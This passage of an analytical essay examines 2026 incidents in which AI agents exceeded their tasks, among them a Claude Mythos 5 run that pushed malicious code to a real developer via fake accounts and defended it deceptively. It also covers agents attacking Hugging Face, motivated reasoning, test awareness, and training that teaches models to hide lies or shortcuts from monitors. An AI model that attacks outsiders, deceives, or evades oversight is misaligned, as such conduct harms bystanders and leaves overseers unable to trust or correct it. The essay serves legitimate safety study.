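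2. **Did it persist around obstacles?** A malfunction usually stops at the first refusal or repeats the same failed command. An agent that tries a second credential after someone revokes the first is pursuing something.
3. **Does the behaviour recur when the task changes?** The investigator could give the cloud agent a payroll job with no deadline and leave a storage key lying about. If it takes the key, the sales report wasn't the problem.
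4. **Did it gain more access than the task needed?** If 20 machines would have met the Friday deadline and the agent took 400, its task explains only a twentieth of what it took.

None of these signs is decisive alone. Persistence, for instance, can come from a sincere mistake about what the user wants. Three of the summer's incidents differ considerably on these signs.

| | False police tip | Malicious package | Attack on Hugging Face |
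|---|---|---|---|
| Knew it was unwanted | No sign of it | Partly | Yes, in many transcripts |
| Persisted | The form presented no obstacle | Yes | Yes, for days |
| Recurred | Anthropic disclosed a similar case on another site | Yes, with clearer signs that the target was real | Yes, but far less often in ChatGPT's usual setting |
| Excess access | None | Yes, inside a stranger's systems | Yes, on 41 servers |

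The police tip looks like the result of a badly specified task. Anthropic had told Haiku to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and on a page with a tip form, the obvious task is to send a tip. Better judgement would have prevented this, but nothing suggests that Haiku was trying to get anything from the police. Other cases in the October report are less innocent. Fortune notes that Anthropic attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. Getting a state agency's data without paying the fee is a very small power grab, but it bypasses a deliberate barrier.

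The malicious package is the hardest of the three to classify. Anthropic's evaluation partner had told Mythos 5 that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Virtualization Review reports that the model considered that the internet might be real, and stated that publishing the package would then be a real attack. It published the package after deciding that the setting was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the certificates that secured its connections and thought that a system date in 2026 looked staged.

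In July, Anthropic initially called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", as quoted by Paubox (the harness is the software that runs the model). According to The Decoder, Anthropic argued that the models had reasonably believed they were in a simulation, and that a prompt clearly listing the permitted targets might have prevented the incidents.

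A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic still blamed operational security, but it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. By September it had run the third of the tests above, in which it edited the transcript to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. Anthropic found that the model still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm.

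That is a good example of what the fourth premise requires. Within six weeks, the developer replaced a reassuring diagnosis with a less reassuring one, which it could do because it had the model, the transcript and a reason to keep looking. If it had stopped in July, it would only have fixed the network settings and written a longer prompt.

The other models in the same partner's tests didn't all behave like Mythos 5. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one organisation's application, then realised that the system wasn't part of its exercise and stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking a real company's website despite apparent evidence that the site was real. The configuration error that let all of these models reach the internet doesn't explain why one stopped and another continued.

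### "It's not gone rogue"

Many security experts think this makes too much of some badly run tests. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the agent that attacked Hugging Face had "not gone rogue." "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said. It had cheated because that was a way to finish the task.

There is a good deal of evidence for this reading. OpenAI had set persistent agents to break into software, with some safeguards off, some tasks impossible and a route to the internet open. That setup can explain the behaviour without assuming that the agents had hidden ambitions. They also showed little sign of trying to preserve themselves, and the behaviour became much rarer when the model ran in its everyday setting.

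Ross McKerchar of the security firm Sophos concludes that the attack was more about containment than about the attacker, and that the security practices of the past thirty years still determine how such an event turns out. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* takes a similar view of the Claude incidents, describing an environment that accidentally gave the model false information, which the model treated as true.

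*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) raises a general worry about how people choose and interpret such cases, comparing research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers then were fond of anecdotes. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird", people took this for an invented word, though she may have been signing that there was water and a bird. When Herbert Terrace reviewed video of his chimpanzee, Nim, he found that Nim had mostly been responding to his teachers' prompts. Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in work on scheming. Researchers attribute human traits to AI too readily, rely on striking examples, and lack a clear theory of what would count as evidence against their claims.

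An agent that writes "however task impossible, peers doing it" in its reasoning is the kind of example they have in mind. The phrase sounds like a guilty conscience, but it might also be something a text predictor produces in that position, with little bearing on what the agent does next.

The total of four serious incidents in 481 million transcripts, about one in 120 million, supports the deflationary view less than it seems to, because almost none of those transcripts involved a model with both a reason and an opportunity to attack a stranger. The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 both in a hacking exercise with internet access switched on and safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. When the institute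 replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attack.

Woodward's remark also appeared the day after OpenAI's disclosure, five weeks before anyone outside the company had analysed the transcripts. The transcripts showed that many agents knew the attack was outside their task. In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it means that the model developed malicious goals. He said hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to do the task.

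The two sides agree about much of what happened but disagree about what would prevent it. If the agents were only following orders, clearer orders should be enough. Mythos 5 is evidence against this, since it kept attacking when the situation was clearer. The research model that stopped by itself fits the prediction better. The deflationary reading is right that containment would have prevented most of the harm. But containing an agent doesn't show that it is well-behaved, and the early-warning argument depends on what the agent itself is like.

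### Looking for the cause

After the attack on Hugging Face, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers in charge. According to The Decoder, METR wants these investigations to answer questions about the event itself, including how the agent's reasoning developed, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also wants to know whether a particular training run rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause.

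This is a fair answer to Summerfield and colleagues because it replaces the anecdote with an experiment. METR asks for the access investigators need to answer the questions. They have to run the model themselves in similar situations to find out whether a behaviour recurs, and search the training data for earlier cases to find out where it came from. METR would also like ablation tests, in which developers remove part of the training data, train again and see whether the behaviour disappears. If an agent stops taking credentials after developers remove the tasks that rewarded it for breaking out of its test environment, that is much stronger evidence of where the behaviour came from than anything the agent wrote about its reasons.

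Few investigations have come close to this. METR's investigators at OpenAI could not test whether the behavior recurred or where it came from. Anthropic's arrangement with METR looks better. SecurityWeek reports that METR has wide-ranging access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript so outsiders can check the company's interpretation of it.

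METR says that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests releasing basic facts sooner. The delay matters for the fifth premise because a developer may train a new model while people are still arguing about the old one.

### How far one piece of evidence should move an investigator

Suppose an engineer initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that an incident reflects misalignment, meaning that the agent will take access it knows it shouldn't have. The alternative is that the agent misunderstood the situation and would have stopped if it had understood.

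She replays the incident with a clear statement that the target is real and off limits, and the agent attacks anyway. Say that a misaligned agent would do this 60 per cent of the time and a confused one 15 per cent of the time. The result is four times likelier under misalignment. To update, she multiplies the odds by that ratio:

(1/4) × (0.60/0.15) = 1.

The odds are now even, a probability of 50 per cent. If the agent had stopped, the ratio would have been 0.40/0.85, or 0.47, and the probability would have fallen to about 11 per cent. A test is worth running when its result could either raise or lower her estimate.

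Much of the evidence that makes headlines has a ratio close to 1. The agents broke into a company, but confused agents with the same orders might well have done so too. Their persistence is also weak evidence, because OpenAI had trained them to persist.

The calculation also shows why anecdotes are weak evidence. Suppose the engineer replays the incident ten times and reports only that the agent attacked at least once. A misaligned agent is nearly certain to do that, but a confused one will do it 80 per cent of the time, since it has ten chances. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.25, so the probability of misalignment rises from 20 per cent to 24. A report that the agent attacked in six runs out of ten would be far more informative. For the same reason, the UK test's 9 in 43 is more informative than Anthropic's October cases, which came without any rates.

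She also can't keep multiplying as if the observations were independent. An agent that knew the act was unwanted is more likely to have persisted, so the two observations partly overlap. The starting odds are also a matter of judgement. Someone who starts at 1 to 99 ends up at about 4 per cent after the same replay, and can reasonably ask for more tests but can't reasonably stay at 1 per cent.

People can act before they are certain of the cause. If a bug and a power grab are equally likely, it makes sense to fix the configuration error and keep investigating the agent, because making an unnecessary repair does much less harm than leaving out a necessary one.

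### Near misses in other fields

People may still not draw the right lesson. Psychologists have studied how people respond to near misses, events in which only luck prevented serious harm, and most of the results are discouraging.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA staff and contractors to judge a fictional manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft, who skipped some checks under time pressure. The manager's decisions were the same in all three versions of the story, but the endings differed. In one, the mission went well. In another, a design flaw caused a fault, and the spacecraft survived only because of where the sun happened to be. In the third, the same fault destroyed the mission. Participants judged the manager who got lucky about as favourably as the one whose spacecraft had no fault, and judged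 the one whose mission failed more harshly.

In another experiment, participants decided whether a Mars rover should drive on with a dust storm in the forecast. Those who had heard that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to take the risk. Dillon and Tinsley found that the earlier escapes changed how dangerous a given probability felt more than they changed participants' estimates of the probability.

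Some of that confidence would be justified if the risk were unknown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each storm has either a 25 per cent or a 1 per cent chance of wrecking the rover. The rover's chance of surviving three storms would be 42 per cent at the higher risk and 97 per cent at the lower, so three escapes would multiply the odds that the risk is the lower one by about 2.3. But when engineers have already worked out the risk, a few lucky escapes shouldn't change their estimate much.

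How people describe a near miss also affects how cautious they are afterwards. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines decisions about hazards such as hurricanes. People took fewer precautions when they saw an earlier escape as a disaster that didn't happen, and more when they saw it as one that almost happened.

Anthropic described the real-world impact of the Philadelphia tip as minimal. The police department, in a statement about the same incident, referred to "real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers". If the hurricane results carry over, a developer that reads only Anthropic's description will do less in response.

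Airline records suggest that this happens outside the laboratory too. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) compared US airlines' accidents and near misses from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after accidents, both their own and other companies', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without any clear sign of serious danger.

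The mildest clumsy attempts are therefore more likely to be missed or taken for bugs than the conspicuous ones. A break-in at another company looks dangerous to anyone, but an unpaid database fee doesn't, even if the same willingness to get around barriers led to both.

The comparison has limits, because the participants in the spacecraft study knew what had caused the fault, whereas an engineer reading an agent's log first has to work out whether there was a near miss at all. That probably makes the problem worse, since the engineer can always blame a malfunction. On the other hand, an AI developer can run the same agent through the same situation a thousand times and count how often it ends badly, while airlines can rarely repeat an incident.

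Aviation also has institutions that most AI developers lack. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that aviation, healthcare and industry have formal systems for reporting near misses as well as accidents, which allow people to study patterns across many cases. Such a system would help with the unpaid fees and false tips, which reveal little individually, but it would not settle how to interpret them. Unlike an aircraft, a later AI model may also behave differently because a published report was in its training data.

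## Fixes that remove the behaviour but not its cause

Suppose the engineer correctly concludes that the cloud agent knew the account was off limits and took the machines anyway. She now has to fix the cause. Removing the opportunity may not be enough. After OpenAI rebuilt its package server, agents started a new message board there within two days. The obvious next step is to train the agent in similar situations, penalising it for taking access it shouldn't have until it stops. The agent will then behave differently in those situations, but perhaps for the wrong reason.

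Carlsmith uses lying to explain what he means by a band-aid. Trainers can penalise only the lies they catch, so a system may learn "don't tell lies that would get detected" when they wanted it to learn not to lie. He adds that training might help the system distinguish lies people can detect from lies they can't, because each penalty gives it evidence of what they can detect.

### A hundred lies

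Suppose a system tells 100 lies during a test and its developers can detect 70 of them. They train it until those 70 are gone. They now detect no lies, but the system still tells the other 30.

That assumes the training had no effect on the other 30. Let *g* be the share of undetectable lies that disappear along with the detectable ones, so that 30(1 − *g*) remain. The value of *g* is 1 if the system has learned to be honest and 0 if it has learned only which lies to avoid. The system can also end up telling more than 30 lies, because lies usually serve a purpose and it may replace a lie that developers catch with one that they don't. If it does this for half of the 70, it still tells 65 lies, and the developers measure zero, as they do in the other cases.

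If a system is penalised for lying before it can tell which of its lies people will detect, it can't give up only those, so the penalty should discourage the rest too. But a system can learn to avoid detection without understanding how detection works. In an example Carlsmith cites from simulated evolution, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his digital organisms replicated. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's speed in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating in it. When Ofria randomised the environment's inputs to make it harder to recognise, the organisms evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, so some passed the test by luck and sped up again afterwards.

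Developers have some chance, but no certainty, of catching most lies. Suppose they have a 90 per cent chance of catching each of 40 lies, a 50 per cent chance for each of another 30, and a 5 per cent chance for each of the last 30. Each round of training removes only the lies they catch.

| Rounds of training | Lies told | Lies caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 52.5 | 53% |
| 1 | 47.5 | 12.5 | 26% |
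| 2 | 35.0 | 5.5 | 16% |
| 3 | 29.5 | 3.2 | 11% |

After three rounds of repairs, developers catch 94 per cent fewer lies, although the system tells only 70 per cent fewer. The share they catch has fallen from about half to about a ninth, because the repairs mainly removed the lies that were easiest to detect. Most of the remaining lies were hard to detect from the start, and the system hasn't become any better at lying. Developers can counter this by building better detectors between rounds, and Carlsmith allows that people's ability to detect bad behaviour may grow along with the systems.

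If they don't, they may draw the wrong conclusion when they stop seeing lies. They could conclude that the system's aims have improved, as the people who ran the training will be inclined to do. If the system has also become more capable, they could decide that the old lies came from low intelligence, which is the misreading Carlsmith warns about. That conclusion is more dangerous because it suggests that the next, more capable system will need less checking.

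### A penalty on written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by not writing about it, and the second is often easier. Anyone who relied on the reasoning to find shortcuts would have missed about one in nine before the penalty and more than one in three after it. Their charts would also have shown a large improvement. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

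The investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on written reasoning, and OpenAI's new monitoring does too, so such a penalty can do damage well beyond one training run.

### What Claude Mythos 5 did to a stranger's project

The clearest evidence about whether newer models have improved comes from a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) hacking exercise that went wrong in late July 2026. AISI ran it 122 times with several models and counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5.

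XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run in detail. Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. After permitted methods failed, it concluded that the target got software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and looked for a project that seemed to fit. It chose one belonging to a real developer who had nothing to do with the exercise.

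Mythos 5 got around GitHub's sign-up checks, submitted a malicious change to the project, and urged the developer by email to approve it. When another developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 used a fake account to argue that it was safe. It called the problems an "honest mistake", pretended to correct them, and tried to add the malicious code again. Nobody approved the change, and the model kept trying until it reached the limit on how much text it could produce.

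This attempt to gain access was more sophisticated than the cloud agent's. Mythos 5 expected the developer to hesitate and had a plan for that. It still failed because people read the code, and the institute had the complete record afterwards.

### Knowing better and attacking anyway

Long tasks produce more text than a model can work with at once, so the software around it periodically replaces the record with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used such a summary to replay the incident at AISI. They took the record up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and edited the summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating responses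 from the internet so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, they asked the model directly about the developer.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with all 16 it kept attacking in every run. After the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model already gives the right answer when asked, so a developer who tested it with questions would find little to fix. Training it on more questions might improve its answers without changing what it does in the middle of a difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over to direct questions better than to long tasks, but they lacked the detailed information about the training needed to check this.

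When asked whether the developer was real, Mythos 5 often argued that the developer was a character in the exercise. The researchers catalogued 15 such arguments that they considered plainly invalid, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. In 90 per cent of its answers, the model cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have one. In 12 per cent, it treated the year 2026 as a sign that the setting was artificial, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

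Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favoured it. If a model completes more tasks when it believes a harmful route is acceptable, rewarding completed tasks may favour models that reason their way to that belief. They stress that their evidence for this is indirect. If they are right, penalising models for openly planning harm could make the problem worse, because a model that has convinced itself its victim is imaginary has no harmful plan to write down. After a separate Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning made the behaviour look justified.

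### Whether the newer models are better

To find out how common such attacks are, AISI built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models through them several times each. Each challenge had a permitted target, and the researchers recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone else. When a model held back, they also recorded the main reason it gave in its reasoning.

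| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
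| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two zeros look alike, but Opus 5.5 mostly declined because an attack would be wrong or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly ran into obstacles. Someone who saw only GPT-5.5's score might have called it safe. OpenAI's more capable GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 32 per cent. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the same increase, which the institute found when it tested Astra before its public release. (Astra is hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of its runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. It may have attacked more freely for that reason.)

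Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs, and the more recent Anthropic models did so much more often.

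Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI had run into this problem a year earlier. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) describes their attempt to train models out of scheming, meaning the secret pursuit of aims their developers don't want. The training taught models written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, and had them reason about those principles before acting. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13 per cent of cases before the training and 0.4 per cent after it.

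But the models' reasoning often showed that they knew they were in an alignment test. When the researchers varied this awareness, they found that more aware models took fewer covert actions, so they couldn't rule out that awareness explained part of the drop. AISI's results show that the problem persists in far more capable models, where a developer most needs to know whether a fix has worked.

A simple calculation gives some idea of how much test awareness could lower the measured rate of attacks. Suppose a model recognises the test in a share *e* of runs and never attacks in those, but attacks at a rate *u* in the rest. The measured rate is then *u*(1 − *e*). If Opus 5 had the same *u* as Mythos 5, it would have to recognise more than 98 per cent of the tests to bring the measured rate down from 60 per cent to 1. If it recognised only 80 per cent of them, its rate in the other runs would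 be 5 per cent, which is five times the published rate but still far below that of Mythos 5.

So unless the model recognises almost every test, some of the improvement is probably real. However, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so counts based on that reasoning could be too low. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45 per cent of the time, far more often than it had mentioned the possibility while working.

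The replay gives another reason for caution. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 hardly ever delivered an attack in the 100 new challenges, but both often continued an attack that Mythos 5 had already begun, in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. Only Opus 5.5 never did. (When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour remained clear for Opus 5 but not for Mythos 5.1.) Perhaps Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 have learned not to start such an attack without learning to abandon one under way. In an ordinary deployment, an agent might take over a half-finished job from another agent and never have to decide whether to start it.

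### Repairs that carry over

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence that not every repair is shallow. They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and had each one work on a single failure in a small open model. The ten failures included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to prompts designed to get around a model's rules. Each researcher searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and tried to improve its scores on several safety benchmarks without making it less capable.

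This process could produce a fix that removes the behaviour but not its cause, since the automated researchers were trying to raise a score. But their best methods also worked on a benchmark they hadn't used, in audits with many turns of questioning, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In the toy case, a result like that means *g* is well above zero. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method, and their methods did worse, though they had only one attempt while the automated researchers could learn from the results of earlier attempts.

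Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public benchmarks for them already exist. They note that automated research is riskier when people must rely on flawed judgement to decide whether a fix has worked, because errors can go undetected. The 30 undetectable lies are an example of this problem. Small models may also be poor at recognising tests, so a method that makes them more honest could affect a model like Opus 5.5 differently. The study is good evidence that training against measured failures can also reduce unmeasured ones, but it doesn't establish that this will continue once a system can tell which failures people measure.

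Developers can also fix the cause of a behaviour without penalising anything. OpenAI found that it had rewarded agents for breaking out of their test environments, and it could remove those rewards. Agents would then be less likely to learn the habit, whereas a penalty added later has to counteract a habit they already have. To do this, a developer first has to trace the behaviour to the tasks that rewarded it. If the habit is already established, the developer also has to train again from an earlier point.

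### Telling a deep repair from a shallow one

A developer can learn more from a detector that it keeps out of training. Suppose in the toy case a second detector catches 40 of the original 100 lies, and the developer never uses its findings to penalise the system. After training, the first detector finds nothing. If the second now catches 12, the true number of lies has probably fallen from 100 to about 30. If it catches none, the system has probably become honest. This estimate works only if the detectors have unrelated blind spots. Two detectors that both read a model's written reasoning would have missed many of the same shortcuts at Google.

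New situations test a repair in much the same way, if they differ from the training in ways that matter. For the cloud agent, changing the sales records to payroll data while leaving the same credential in the same file would be a weak test. A better test would let the agent discover that another agent had already rented the machines, then check whether it returns or uses them, because AISI's replay suggests that a model can pass many tests of whether it starts an attack and still fail a test of whether it stops one.

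The stated reasons in AISI's table suggest another check. If a model holds back because of a practical barrier, such as a sign-up page it can't get past, testers can remove the barrier in a simulation and run the model again. The repair should still work if it changed the model's aims, but it won't if it depended on the barrier.

Testers can also vary what the model believes about being tested, as Schoen and colleagues did. If it behaves worse when it thinks nobody is evaluating it, the repair depends at least partly on the model believing it is being tested. The model isn't necessarily scheming, since noticing a test of its conduct might make it think harder about the rules, but the developer still shouldn't expect the tested behaviour in ordinary use. The same researchers also recommended testing repairs on a model that already has bad aims. Developers can train such aims into a copy, apply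 the repair, and check whether the copy has lost the aims or only learned to hide them.

All of these tests rely on behaviour, which a capable system may be able to control. Inspecting the system's internal activity could provide more direct evidence. If the cloud agent leaves a credential alone, for example, its internal activity might show whether it was estimating the chance of an alert or never considered using the credential. Carlsmith doubts that this would answer every question, since people might understand some of a system's mechanisms and still be unable to predict an agent much more capable than they are. For the models of 2026, even a partial answer would help investigators tell whether a model has better aims or has only become better at recognising tests.

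A fix does not have to hold in every situation. Carlsmith distinguishes a system that would never seek power in unintended ways, whatever it encountered, from one that won't do so in the situations it will actually face. The lower standard may be enough for an agent with a narrow job and few permissions. It is harder to rely on when an agent has internet access and weeks to work, because testers can't list the situations it will face.

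When a repaired model fails a test, the developer's quickest response is to add that test to the training and continue until the model passes. This may well improve the model, but passing that test is no longer independent evidence that the repair worked. The developer needs a new test to find out whether the second repair addressed the cause of the behaviour any better than the first.

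## How long the period of clumsy attempts might last

Developers can learn from clumsy attempts only while agents still make them, and repeatedly repairing and testing an agent takes time. The *warning period* runs from the first clumsy attempts until systems know enough to stop making them. Garfinkel hoped that gradual progress would give people plenty of warning, but Carlsmith gives a reason to doubt this in footnote 148 of his 2021 report.

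### Seeing the gain and seeing the risk

If AI systems become able early enough to judge whether a particular power grab will succeed, Carlsmith writes in the footnote, people might see widespread, open power-seeking only briefly, or never. An agent needs some understanding of the world to see what it would gain from money or computing power. That understanding may be "closely akin" to what it needs to see the downsides of getting caught and to avoid it. An agent that can see the gains might therefore soon be able to do both, even if AI in general improves gradually.

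The cloud agent shows why this is plausible. If it works out that the credential is valuable, it probably knows that somebody pays for cloud machines. It needs to learn little more to realise that this person will read the bill. A language model may even learn both facts from the same page, since guides to renting cloud machines often explain how to set up a spending alert.

But an agent can also come to value credentials through practice. If using whatever it found in configuration files helped it finish jobs in training, it may keep doing so without knowing who pays. Some of OpenAI's agents had picked up habits like this before July 2026, when training rewarded them for breaking out of their test environments. Such an agent would have to learn about the finance department separately, and its training may never require that. Carlsmith offers the claim in the footnote only as a possibility,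 and it is more likely to be true of agents that reason their way to a power grab than of agents that have learned one by habit.

### Three claims about speed

People who expect little warning often say that AI progress will be abrupt, which can mean at least three things. Progress is *fast* if systems go from a lower level of ability to a much higher and riskier one in a short time. It is *discontinuous* if they do this much faster than past trends would have predicted. Carlsmith points out that progress can be fast without being discontinuous, because the earlier trend may already have been steep. He argues that serious risks can arise even when progress is neither. The third meaning is the one in the footnote, which claims that there may be a *short gap* between two particular abilities. This could be true at any overall speed.

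The decision model shows how the three differ. With the numbers used earlier, the system stops attempting grabs when its awareness of the counter-reaction, *a*, reaches about 0.65. If *a* is *a*₀ when the attempts begin and grows by *g* a year, the warning period in years is

(0.65 − *a*₀) / *g*.

| Awareness when attempts begin | Growth per year | Warning period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 3 years |
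| 0.2 | 0.9 | 6 months |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 4 months |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | About 3 weeks |
| 0.7 | Any | None |

For a system that starts out knowing little about people, faster growth cuts the period from three years to six months. But a system that already understands people fairly well when it first notices the credential gives only four months of warning, even at the slow rate. These figures illustrate Carlsmith's point that evidence of gradual progress tells us about the growth rate, *g*, but not the starting level, *a*₀.

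A sudden jump in awareness could remove the warning period. If one training run raised awareness from 0.2 to 0.7, no model would have a level in between, even if progress was slow before and after.

Developers release models one at a time, so even steady progress reaches the public in steps. Suppose a new model comes out every four months, and the first has an awareness of 0.2. Nine successive models make clumsy attempts at the slow rate, but only two do at the fast rate, with awareness of 0.2 and 0.5. With only two models, a developer has one chance to see whether a repair to the first carried over to the second.

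A developer that has understood the early failures can change how it trains its systems both during the warning period and during the silent period that follows, before power grabs become worthwhile again.

### Too weak to frighten anyone, too strong to fail

In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, Kokotajlo (2020) thought there was "a very narrow range of AI capability" between systems too stupid to do damage that would scare people and systems too smart to fail at a takeover if they tried. If so, developers could skip this range entirely.

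He had set a very high bar for what counts as scaring people, asking for a single event that would change the minds of half the current sceptics. One commenter replied that COVID-19 would probably fail this test as a warning about pandemics that could end humanity. Another could think of only one event that might pass, people having to divert an asteroid from hitting the Earth.

The first commenter also asked whether the claim was true of humans. Very few people could take over a country, but many could do something that frightens everyone who hears about it. The commenter expected most AI systems to behave well, with occasional scandals in which AI employees embezzled money, AI assistants threatened their users or AI soldiers deserted. Such scandals would not occur if every misaligned system wanted only to take over the world and waited for an opportunity, but the commenter put the probability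 of that at perhaps 10 to 20 per cent.

Kokotajlo accepted much of this. He agreed that a series of smaller events could persuade people just as well as one large event, and was much more likely. He thought the disagreement came from the bar he had set, and that smaller incidents would count if persuading a tenth of the sceptics were enough.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were capable enough to break into another company and alarm many people, but nowhere near capable enough to take over the world. So the range between those two levels of capability was wide enough to include at least some models of 2026. The incident probably fell well short of the original standard, since experts such as Alan Woodward saw it as a badly run test.

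A narrow range of ability also need not mean a short time, because developers can cross it slowly. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI is unlikely to stay for long at about the level of the best human scientists, which suggests a quick crossing. Human intelligence is limited partly by how large a head can pass through the birth canal, whereas a developer can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. But the essay also predicts that weak AI systems will have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills. Such a system can be too strong in one respect and too weak in another, which is how a clumsy attempt comes about.

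### Tests of awareness

Researchers have measured several abilities that resemble awareness of the counter-reaction. The most studied is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts from tests and ordinary use and asked 12 models to tell them apart. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Scores rose with each newer release. Between each company's oldest and newest models tested, the score went from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google and from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI.

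These differences reflect more than progress. Anthropic's lowest score belongs to Claude Haiku 4.5 and its highest to Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, so part of the increase comes from size. Scores also depend on how the questions are worded. A set chosen to suit one model can lower another's score by up to 0.08, which is more than OpenAI's entire gain.

According to the same paper, the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be in a test rose from 20 to 80 per cent while Anthropic was training it. If an agent's awareness of the counter-reaction can rise that quickly, a developer could begin a training run with a clumsy agent and finish it with a careful one. Any warning would then appear only in transcripts from the middle of training, which few people read.

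More recent models raise the question almost constantly. In one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's work. *EvalDetectBench* measures only whether models can recognise a test when asked. Its researchers treat their scores as an upper limit on unprompted recognition, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked.

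A model could recognise every test and still understand society so poorly that it believes nobody would notice a real theft. It would then behave well in the laboratory but make clumsy attempts outside it, so the warning period would end first in the laboratory, where failures do the least harm.

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test of 18 models on 15 abilities, including following what one person thinks another believes, knowing social customs and judging the limits of their own knowledge. For comparison, 12 engineers, 12 doctoral students and 12 high-school students took a shorter version.

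| Group | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Best model | 66.8 |
| Engineers | 66.7 |
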